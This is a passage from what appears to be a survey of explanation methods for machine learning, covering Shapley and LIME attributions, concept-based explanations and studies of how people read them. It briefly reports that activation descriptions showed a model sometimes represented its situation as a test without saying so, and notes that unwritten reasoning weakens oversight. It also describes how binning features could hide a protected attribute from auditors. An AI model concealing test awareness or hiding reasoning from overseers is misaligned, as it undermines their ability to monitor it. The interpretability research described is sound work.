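Individual tokens are also awkward units for a long prompt, and researchers have proposed several larger ones. *BottleHumor* (2025) introduces SentenceSHAP, which removes whole sentences and compares the answers by their meaning, as measured by a second language model. It scores each sentence by the average similarity with it minus the average similarity without it. If all combinations are equally likely, this is what LIME computes with a very wide kernel, and it generally differs from the Shapley value when there are more than two sentences. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) mentions SyntaxSHAP, which scores grammatical units, but itself uses "influencing factors" that bear on a forecast. These factors are easy to understand, but the method combines them into a new probability estimate, so it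 does more than explain the model's original answer.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Shapley values may no longer add up to the difference between the full prompt's value and the empty prompt's value, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP*. An exact calculation normally guarantees this sum because the value of each intermediate coalition is added in some places and subtracted in others, and these terms cancel out. If the program queries the model again each time it needs that value, the results may differ and the terms may not fully cancel.

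Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the correct total and saves model runs. The attributions remain random, because another run would store different answers. Even a sentence with no influence can get a non-zero attribution, since the stored answers with and without it may differ by chance. Averaging several answers for each coalition would reduce this error but multiply the number of model runs.

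Naudot and colleagues also examine a version that takes less computation because it varies only a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time and keeps the rest. In their four-part example, the attributions add up to 1.25 when they should add up to 2, and two parts with identical roles get different values, 0.5 and 0.25.

Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can avoid random answers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies how much a model's answer to a question about an image depends on the question's text compared with the image. It holds fixed the answer the model gave to the full input and computes separate Shapley values for each token of that answer. The result is a table with one row for each part of the input and one column for each answer token. However, the model can always see the earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer begins "the dog is", the model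 can still complete it when the image patch with the dog is missing, so the patch may get little credit for the later tokens.

*TokenShapley* (2025) traces the tokens of an answer back to the documents supplied with the question. It avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model, which relies on the most similar stored examples and whose Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, and whether they also describe the language model depends on how well the nearest-neighbour model imitates it.

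For some tasks, the prompt already has natural parts, such as table columns. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gave language models rows of financial data and asked them for the probability of an outcome. It computed SHAP values for the columns rather than for individual tokens, and separately asked the models which features they thought would have a positive or negative impact. Using columns as units makes it possible to compare the SHAP values with the models' answers column by column.

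### Encoded and binned columns

Table columns usually have names, but the columns a model receives may not be the ones a person would name. One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with a separate yes/no column for each category. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-smoker whose record contains "smoker = yes: 0" and "smoker = no: 1". An explanation may give a high attribution to both columns or to only one, although they contain the same fact. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of all columns from one original feature. This is a sensible summary, but as the example of duplicate columns showed, the sum can differ from the attribution a single combined feature would get.

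Engineered columns raise a similar problem. If a lender's model uses the ratio of debt to income, an applicant can't tell from a large attribution for the ratio whether the debt was high or the income low. When the table contains both income and the ratio, separate attributions also split income's influence between two entries.

Grouping a feature's values into ranges can change its importance ranking. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, but it dropped to fifth when they replaced exact ages with 12 ranges and kept the model fixed. When they retrained the model on grouped ages, age's rank changed by up to 20 places for some people. The data has only eight features, but one-hot encoding had created many more columns to rank.

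A company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected characteristic from an auditor who sees only the prepared data. Hwang and colleagues had a program search for age ranges that made age look unimportant while keeping most outcomes the same. For race, they simply put Black and White people in one category, which brought the importance of race close to zero in a model of public health insurance. An auditor with access to the raw data could still find discrepancies, because with two age ranges in the income data, the explanations matched the original outcome for about 89% of people.

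In a later controlled comparison, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether LIME is equally sensitive. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data, again to predict incomes above $50,000, and kept it fixed throughout. A program replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range before passing it to the forest. There were three, five or ten ranges, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people under every condition, and also ran both methods repeatedly on the original ages to measure how much the attributions vary by chance.

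The table shows the typical change in age's attribution divided by the typical difference between two runs on unchanged data. If the value is below 1, a user comparing two single runs couldn't tell the effect from noise.

| Age ranges | SHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
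| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in two. The forest's overall accuracy barely changed, so a routine accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the effect. Depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

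The experiment doesn't show that SHAP is malfunctioning or that LIME is more robust. With three ranges of equal width, the forest receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP's result is exactly what it would give for the unchanged forest if both the person's age and the background ages had been rounded this way. A 40-year-old and a 29-year-old should often get different attributions. SHAP's values must also add up to the new prediction, while LIME's constant term can absorb a change in the score. LIME may also fit a straight line through the steps between ranges, or its random variation may hide a real effect. The experiment can't separate these possible causes.

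Rankings were much more stable than in the examples from Hwang and colleagues. In every condition, the top three features were typically the same before and after grouping. Patel treated each categorical column as one unit, which leaves only 12 places in the ranking, and reported typical results instead of extreme cases. The study covers one data set, one feature and one type of model, so its ratios shouldn't be applied elsewhere. Patel also switched off LIME's default setting, which sorts numerical features into LIME's own ranges. With that setting on, explanations use age ranges even if the model receives exact ages.

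LIME's own ranges also lose information, because a component is 0 for every range except the one the person falls in. For a patient with normal blood pressure, very low and very high readings both count as "absent", even if the model considers only one of them dangerous. Sokol and Flach suggest using a decision tree to place the boundaries where the model's predictions change. They tested this on four data sets, using the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions. On house prices, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar prices together better than the usual split into quarters did with 441.

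### Replacing the units

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can reply that the methods don't require any of these units. Any part of the input can be a component if someone can write a program that removes it. Knab and colleagues list versions of LIME whose components are whole objects outlined by the Segment Anything model, pieces of a time series, or the piano, vocals and drums in a recording. In the sepia example, a component called "sepia tone" could be 1 for the original colours and 0 for a colour-corrected copy, and LIME would then give it a large coefficient.

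This is a good reply to the claim that LIME can never explain such a model, but someone has to suspect the colour before running the explanation. Superpixels need no such guess, which makes them convenient for exploring an unfamiliar model but also leaves their results very open to interpretation. Outlines of whole objects match what people see, but a model that relies on fur texture or a strip of background may not divide the image that way.

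The gap between a model's inputs and the units of its explanation is smallest in tables whose columns already mean something to people. Sokol and Flach point out that such features often need no translation, unlike pixels or word embeddings. A doctor who sees a large attribution for "blood pressure: 180", or a loan officer who sees one for "missed payments: 3", knows which fact about the person the model received. Many medical and credit models use columns like these. If their explanations use the original columns and show any grouping or encoding applied to them, the choice of units usually causes less trouble than the choice of what replaces an absent value.

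## Attributing predictions to human concepts

A loan officer who reads "missed payments: 3" gets the name of a property along with its attribution. A heat map, which colours each part of an image by its attribution, gives no names, so people supply their own, as the students did with snow in the husky study. The sentence "the model said zebra because of the stripes" then combines three claims:

1. The input contains the concept: there are stripes in the photo.
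2. The model represents the concept: some of the network's internal numbers track whether an image has stripes.
3. The prediction depends on the concept: the score would change if the stripes changed and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose a photo shows a brown horse with dark bars of shadow from a slatted fence across its flank. A classifier gives "zebra" a score of 0.8. Covering the flank with grey lowers the score to 0.2, so a heat map marks the flank. The map marks a place without describing what is there, so someone still has to decide whether bars of shadow count as stripes. The map also doesn't establish that the network represents stripes, because a network that measures only the contrast between neighbouring pixels could give the same scores. The score may not even depend on the bars, since the grey patch also hid the horse's coat and outline. Editing out the shadow and leaving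 the horse would test that directly.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) state these distinctions mathematically in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They split a network into a first part, which turns an input into a list of internal numbers called activations, and a second part, which turns the activations into a score. A concept is a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The network represents the concept if another function can recover roughly the same value from the activations. The second part determines whether the score depends on the concept. If the activations were "amount of stripes" and "brightness", and the second part used only brightness, the network would represent stripes, but the amount of stripes would have no effect on the score.

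### Testing a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV ("Testing with Concept Activation Vectors"), which looks for a concept in the activations and then measures the score's sensitivity to it. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the inside of the network. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst takes these steps:

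1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept's vector.
4. For each zebra photo, calculate the slope of the zebra score in that direction.
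5. Report the share of zebra photos with a positive slope. This is the TCAV score.

The slope is the dot product of the score's gradient and the concept's vector. For example, if the score rises by 2 per unit of one activation and falls by 1 per unit of another, and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The component is therefore a direction in the network's activations. Without removing the concept, TCAV measures the slope of the class's output, meaning how fast it would change with a tiny step towards "more striped". This avoids having to choose a substitute for an absent concept, but the result holds only for tiny steps, and the shifted activations may not correspond to any possible photo. The TCAV score also describes a whole class of images. It is the fraction of those images with a positive slope, regardless of the slope's size, so three photos with slopes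 of 0.1 and one with a slope of −5 give a score of 0.75.

Any collection of images, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photos, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

The researchers also tested TCAV on networks where they could estimate the right answer another way. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photos with a caption written on them. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in the others random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy to see what it had learned to use. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture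 than on the caption. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

A medical example suggests that TCAV could help experts understand a model's errors. A network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at level 1.

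### Shapley values over discovered concepts

TCAV tests concepts one at a time, so high scores for several concepts don't show that they cover everything the model uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that searches for directions in the activations that together preserve the information needed for classification. The method also favours directions that differ from one another. For each direction, it favours similarity among the best-matching image patches or phrases, so that people have a chance of recognising what those examples have in common.

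To measure what a set of concepts preserves, the program describes each input only by how strongly its parts match those concepts. A small network converts this description back into activations, and the original model's remaining layers classify them. The completeness of the set is

(accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions based only on the concepts can be right 70% of the time, completeness is 0.5. Completeness measures accuracy against the true labels, so a set of concepts could have a completeness of 1 and still lead to different mistakes from the model's.

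ConceptSHAP divides this completeness among the concepts by Shapley's rule. It treats the discovered directions as the players and removes a concept by leaving it out of the conversion back into activations. A concept's score is its average contribution to recovering correct labels over the whole data set. Yeh and colleagues also define a version for a single class, but neither version explains a single prediction.

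Their example of a relationship that TCAV may miss is a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Each concept is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help to predict the output, so each concept has a completeness of 0 on its own, while the pair has a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP gives each concept 0.5. To apply TCAV, suppose the model's output varies smoothly as a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the amounts of the two concepts. Among inputs with an output of 1, increasing the first concept raises the output for those that have it and lowers the output for those that have the second. These two groups are equally large, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which counts as no relationship in the significance test.

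Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. To see how the concepts affected predictions, Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average score for "positive" was 0.516 before the additions.

| Concept | Frequent words in matching phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
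|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The second concept has the largest ConceptSHAP value, but the first moves the score far more. The researchers suspect that the second helps with mildly negative reviews that the first doesn't cover. ConceptSHAP values also don't show direction, since the two negative concepts have positive values. Someone who wants to know what would change a review's score should look at the last column. (The four values add up to 0.90, although by the rule's own logic they should add up to 0.97.)

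Kůr and colleagues compare the concepts with the model's own outputs instead of the true labels. In their framework, a decoder turns the concepts back into activations, and the error in the score is at most the error in the activations multiplied by the fastest rate at which the score can change with them. If the typical activation error is 0.05 and the score can change by at most 4 per unit of activation, the typical score error is at most 0.2. This is an average over many inputs, so a particular patient's error could be larger.

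Their framework also shows that many concept attributions describe the prediction made from the reconstructed activations, which may be 0.7 when the model's actual score is 0.9. The attributions add up to the reconstructed prediction if the score is a linear function of the concepts, but otherwise they may not. For example, if the score is the product of two concepts that both equal 1, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so attribution by removal assigns a total of 2 to a prediction of 1.

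### Objects outlined by segmentation models

LIME and SHAP don't need access to the network's internals if a second model divides the image into objects. *Explain Any Concept*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, uses the Segment Anything model (SAM) for this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes the procedure. SAM divides the photo into segments, and the program fits a fast surrogate to the classifier for that one photo, then uses the surrogate's scores to calculate each segment's Shapley value. The segments are the players, and a segment counts as absent when it is covered.

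The choice of what covers hidden segments matters as much here as it did for superpixels. *LCE* (2024) applies Shapley values to segments of ultrasound images and reports that a classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of showing a benign tumour. If black covers the hidden segments, the Shapley values for an image with a 97% probability of being benign sum to only 0.01, however clearly its segments show a benign tumour.

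*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM's segments as LIME's components. It discards tiny segments, arranges the rest in a hierarchy, with a car above its doors, for example, and assigns leftover areas to the nearest segment. LIME then treats the large segments as it would superpixels, filling hidden ones with average colours. If the car matters to the prediction, the user can run LIME again on its parts.

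One study compared SAM's segments with those of four conventional algorithms on 100 photos, highlighting at most three segments per explanation. When standard LIME used SAM's segments, hiding the highlighted ones changed the predicted class for 72 photos, compared with 33 to 44 for the other algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted segments preserved the class for 77 photos with SAM, compared with 68 to 79 with the others. The first result favours SAM, but its explanations also scored highest for size (0.17, against 0.12 to 0.15), and hiding more of a photo is more likely to change its class.

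In a separate study, 87 people rated explanations for 20 of the photos on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations that used SAM's segments averaged 4.16, and the next best averaged 3.25. People seem to prefer explanations that follow the outlines of objects, but the participants didn't have to predict what the model would do.

SAM doesn't name the regions it outlines. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a later version that finds everything in an image matching a phrase, such as "striped cat", and performs about twice as well as earlier systems on the paper's own benchmark for this task. Its matches are evidence that an image contains a named concept, although it performs poorly on terms from outside its training domains. Hiding the matched object then tests whether the classifier's prediction depends on the object as a whole. Neither step shows whether the classifier represents the object internally.

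### Auditing concept readings

A system that reports "blood vessels: 0.9" for an eye scan may have based this number on the camera's border. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check. Like LIME, the method alters regions of an image and fits a surrogate to the results, but it explains the strength of a concept instead of a class score. An attribution therefore shows how much the "blood vessels" score depends on a region. The surrogate is XGBoost, a model that adds up many decision trees, so it can represent combinations of regions but is harder to read than a short list of coefficients.

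The researchers applied it to photos of the retina, taking concepts from either MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, or a vision-language model. MedSAM's concepts matched the right regions better and had the best-fitting surrogate, with an R² of 0.85. The vision-language model's concepts scored higher on faithfulness for blood vessels and were more stable under some kinds of image fault. A developer would therefore have to check each concept separately.

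The high R² means the surrogate could predict how the concept readings would change, which is possible even if the readings are wrong. The audit can reveal that the "blood vessels" reading responds to the wrong part of an image, but it doesn't include a diagnosis, so a model that passes could still diagnose patients without taking blood vessels into account.

### Predicting a model from concepts and from heat maps

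The usual argument for concepts is that people understand them better than coloured pixels. A good test would show concepts to some people and heat maps to others, then ask both groups to predict what the same model will do, but the evidence so far is less direct.

Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heat maps for networks from the caption experiment. Each person rated how important the picture and the caption were to one network. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The maps came from two gradient methods rather than LIME or SHAP. No participants did the same task with TCAV scores, so the study doesn't measure how much concepts would have helped.

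*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's outputs from concepts. With concepts from ConceptSHAP, they were right 83.3% of the time for beer reviews and 78.3% for news articles, compared with 98.3% and 86.7% with the paper's own method, ECO-Concept. People did better with either method than with no explanation. However, the researchers had picked the two tasks on which people did worst without help, which left the most room for improvement. The figures also don't show whether highlighted words would have helped as much.

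*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to predict a classifier's answers from concept explanations. This makes it easier to compare many methods, but a language model may be able to use an explanation that a person can't follow. *ConEx* (2026) tests people, but only on whether they can recognize a concept. Participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates. They could do this perfectly without knowing how the concept affects the prediction.

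In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people could change a model's concepts and see how this affected its prediction. Experts made fewer changes when they also had heat maps, which the paper interprets as a sign that the maps gave them enough insight. But the experts also said they gave little weight to the model's predictions, so they may have lost interest in testing it. Named concepts probably help people predict what some models will do, but these studies don't establish that concepts work better than heat maps.

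Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an ideal explanation would both name the concept and mark where it is. For the horse photo, showing the label "stripes" with the flank marked would at least let a reader notice that the stripes were a shadow.

### Choosing, finding and naming concepts

TCAV scores only the concepts that someone decides to test. An analyst who suspects that a wolf classifier uses snow may get a high score for "snow" and never try "pale ground". Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts people suggest can introduce confirmation bias. Defenders can reply that testing a rival concept takes little work, since Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine for one class.

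Methods that discover concepts don't need a list of concepts, but someone still has to work out what each discovered concept is. Yeh and colleagues tested this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the best-matching patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five shapes with the researchers' method and three with an older method, ACE. Concepts in photos can be harder to name than shapes. One concept discovered in animal photos was important for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Its patches suggest "grass", but they would also fit "fine green texture".

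The pictures used to define a concept can also change the result. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) examines dataset choice, among other problems. TCAV's significance test only partly guards against this problem, because it varies the random photos but keeps the same concept examples. If every photo in the "striped" set is black and white, all 500 runs may produce similar directions that partly represent the lack of color. Repeating the test with a second, independently collected set of striped photos would be a better check.

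Even a stable direction can mix several properties. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. This mixing can produce false attributions. Suppose a "striped" direction consists of 0.8 units of stripes and 0.6 units of contrast, and a model's score rises by 2 per unit of contrast but does not depend on stripes. The slope along the direction is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for every photo, so "striped" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts, for example by training the linear classifier to separate striped photos from dotted and meshed ones. Properties that all three sets share, such as high contrast, then have less influence on the direction.

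Concept bottleneck models first calculate a value for each named concept, then base the prediction only on those values. But training can put extra information into the values. As Mollapour and colleagues point out, a value labelled "lesion" may also contain other information about the final diagnosis, in which case the prediction depends on more than the lesion.

A model may also use something that people have no word for. Yeh and colleagues conclude that if a set of discovered concepts is nearly complete but makes no sense to anyone, the model may be relying on properties that are hard to explain. Researchers can at least see from a completeness score that the familiar concepts are not enough, which they could not tell from a list of high TCAV scores.

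### Translating activations into text

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such properties without a list of concepts. These are separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each component will stand for one property, which would reduce the mixing problem, but they still have to work out what each one means. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this extra step may often be unnecessary. He reports that in some newer image networks, 99% to 100% of the individual neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, but he presents his wider argument as a working hypothesis.

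Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in sentences, which can express a property that has no single name. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write the descriptions and a second to rebuild the activations from them. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported such findings with other methods. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward truthful descriptions. A description is also evidence only of what the model represents. To show that an answer depends on that representation, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

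Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

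## What people conclude and decide from attributions

Even when a feature has a familiar name, an attribution such as "missed payments: +0.2" may not answer the question of someone who is comparing what happened with one particular alternative. A refused applicant may want to know why a neighbour with a similar income got the loan. A doctor may want to know why a model predicts heart disease instead of the lung disease she suspected.

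### Why this rather than that

Philosophers call questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" contrastive. P is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in this field hold that all why-questions have this form, even if the person doesn't mention a foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that people ask such questions when an event surprises them. The answers are easier to give and follow because they only need to cover the differences between two cases.

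*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, partly because they are simpler to produce than a complete account of a model.

Miller's review of the social science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two from a very large number and treat those as the explanation. Miller also finds that explanations work better when they mention causes than when they mention probabilities or statistical relationships.

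SHAP's built-in foil is the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with that prediction, so nobody who knows the subject would have expected it. In the clinic example from the section on absence, every patient has a score of 0, 2 or 5 and the average is 1.8, so SHAP explains why a patient scored 5 rather than 1.8. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* similarly warns that the "average" patient may not represent typical clinical cases.

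Kumar and colleagues also argue that dividing credit among all the features conflicts with how people select causes. They use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. When people explain why a beetle has longer wings than a normal one, they should prefer to mention the temperature, because every long-winged beetle needs it, whereas either mutation would do. Lipton's preference holds even if we know which mutation the beetle has.

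Suppose a model returns 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones, and we use SHAP to explain its prediction for a warm beetle with only the first mutation. If the baseline is a cold beetle with no mutations, the temperature and the mutation each change the output only when added second, so each gets 0.5. But if the baseline is a cold beetle with the same mutation, the mutation gets 0 and the temperature gets 1.

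SHAP can single out one cause if the analyst knows which alternative the person has in mind and uses it as the baseline. If the analyst uses a general sample of background cases instead, SHAP combines many comparisons, most of which the person never asked about. LIME can limit an explanation to a few components, but it chooses those that best fit the model's scores, which may not be the ones that distinguish the case from the person's alternative.

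Some evidence suggests that professionals want a specific comparison. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop on the design of a diagnostic tool that initially offered feature attributions. Many of the doctors interviewed said they would prefer alternative hypotheses. But we need experiments, not just stated preferences, to show which kind of explanation leads to better decisions.

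### Finding odd words

The original LIME paper includes two favourable experiments besides the one with huskies and wolves. Both used the classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism by relying on words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the words that wouldn't be useful elsewhere. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both versions on new material.

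| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged the classifiers only by their results on the test messages would have chosen the original, which did worse on the web pages. The researchers asked crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, to predict which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw up to six messages, with up to six important words marked for each classifier. There were four conditions with 100 workers each, one for every combination of two ways of finding important words and two ways of choosing messages.

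Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did best when LIME picked out the important words and a program chose messages whose explanations covered many of them. But the simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time, also worked well, so much of the benefit may come from seeing any reasonable list of important words.

In the second experiment, workers improved the original classifier by choosing words to delete. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten words marked in each, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person's choices. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. With the better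 method of choosing messages, they removed about 200 words, of which 174 were selected by at least half of the workers.

These results are useful, since a developer could repeat the procedure with few resources. But both tasks consist of spotting words unrelated to religion. LIME only has to put "Posting" on the list, and whether the coefficient is 0.1 or 0.3 hardly matters. The workers never had to predict how the classifier would label a new message or how its score would change if someone deleted a word. No comparison group edited the classifier without LIME, so the second experiment doesn't show how much LIME helped beyond the workers' own common sense.

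### Dividing credit

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP by asking crowd workers to explain very simple models. Thirty people read about the sickness score and divided a score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 divided $5 among the three men, whose pay depended on the best score any of them achieved. In both cases, the most common answer matched SHAP's, and people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

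The test assumes that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. This is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit in a way people find fair. But the participants already knew the whole model, so they had nothing to learn about it from an explanation. A doctor, by contrast, has attributions but no description of the model, and has to work out how the model behaves. The paper also reports only the most common answers, which could have come from well under half of the participants.

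### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who had to learn from the plots. They first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company, giving each a tutorial and a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For five of them, the model was made of many decision trees and explained with SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, whose plots show the single-feature functions that the model adds up.

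The researchers had added common faults to the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which caused the predictions to jump at 38. They asked questions that gave participants a chance to notice each problem, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
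| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns containing the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Several names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

An experienced data scientist could recognise the first two problems without studying a plot. Few participants noticed the other four, yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7. One SHAP user checked the average ages separately and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The check matched SHAP because both used the same faulty data.

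Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. When asked what the score axis meant in a plot explaining one prediction, only 5.6% described it accurately, and another 16.4% were correct but incomplete. More than half didn't understand it, and many thought it showed the model's prediction or the true outcome. These figures combine users of SHAP and the additive model. In a separate comparison, users of the additive model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users did, and reported less mental effort. Explanation cards could help, since they state which conclusions a reader can draw.

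About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they were paying some attention to the content. But they were no more likely to voice suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all conditions, about two thirds of participants rated it favourably for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings.

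This is strong evidence that professionals can misread these plots without realising it. It doesn't show that the plots made people too willing to deploy the model, because every participant saw some kind of plot. People who saw only the model's accuracy might have been equally willing. The survey participants also couldn't explore the data themselves, which they would be able to do at work.

A plausible explanation can be enough to get a model approved in real projects too. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who watched a company's data scientists present a model to project managers. The managers immediately decided it was useful because some of the most important features matched their business intuition. When other features seemed odd, a data scientist excused them by reminding the managers that models don't process data the way people do.

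### When explanations disagree

One way to check an explanation is to compute another with a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods for the same prediction. Twenty-one had often found that the results disagreed. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Differences in the numbers themselves did not concern them, since 24 of the 25 considered LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values not directly comparable.

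One interviewee had seen two methods explain one model's refusal of a loan. One method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution, and the other gave it a negative one. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, so their trust would have depended on the choice of method.

The researchers also measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more on photos divided into segments along the outlines of objects, sharing 95% of the top features. Those photos probably had few segments each, which makes agreement easier.

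Another 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, took part in a study of how to resolve such conflicts. The network in this study predicted whether COMPAS, a program that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, would rate a person as high or low risk. Participants saw pairs of explanations for its predictions and chose which one to rely on. Where they saw disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the score's slope, got only 7.0%. The main reasons for choosing a method were:

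- its theory or a more recent publication date (33%)
- a better match with intuition (32%)
- the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tables better (23%)

None of these reasons is about what the person wants to find out. For the patient with a fever and a cough, LIME with a narrow kernel gives fever −3 and SHAP gives it +1, and both are correct. The first number is the effect of adding a fever to a cough, and the second averages that effect with the effect of a fever alone. Someone who picks SHAP for its better theory may get a correct number that doesn't answer their question.

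Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work involved either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. The figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in practice. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring methods with good documentation or well-grounded theory, and five had no solution. The other two suggested measuring how closely an explanation matches the model, which at least addresses faithfulness. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but both these responses and the interviews suggest that people lack an established procedure.

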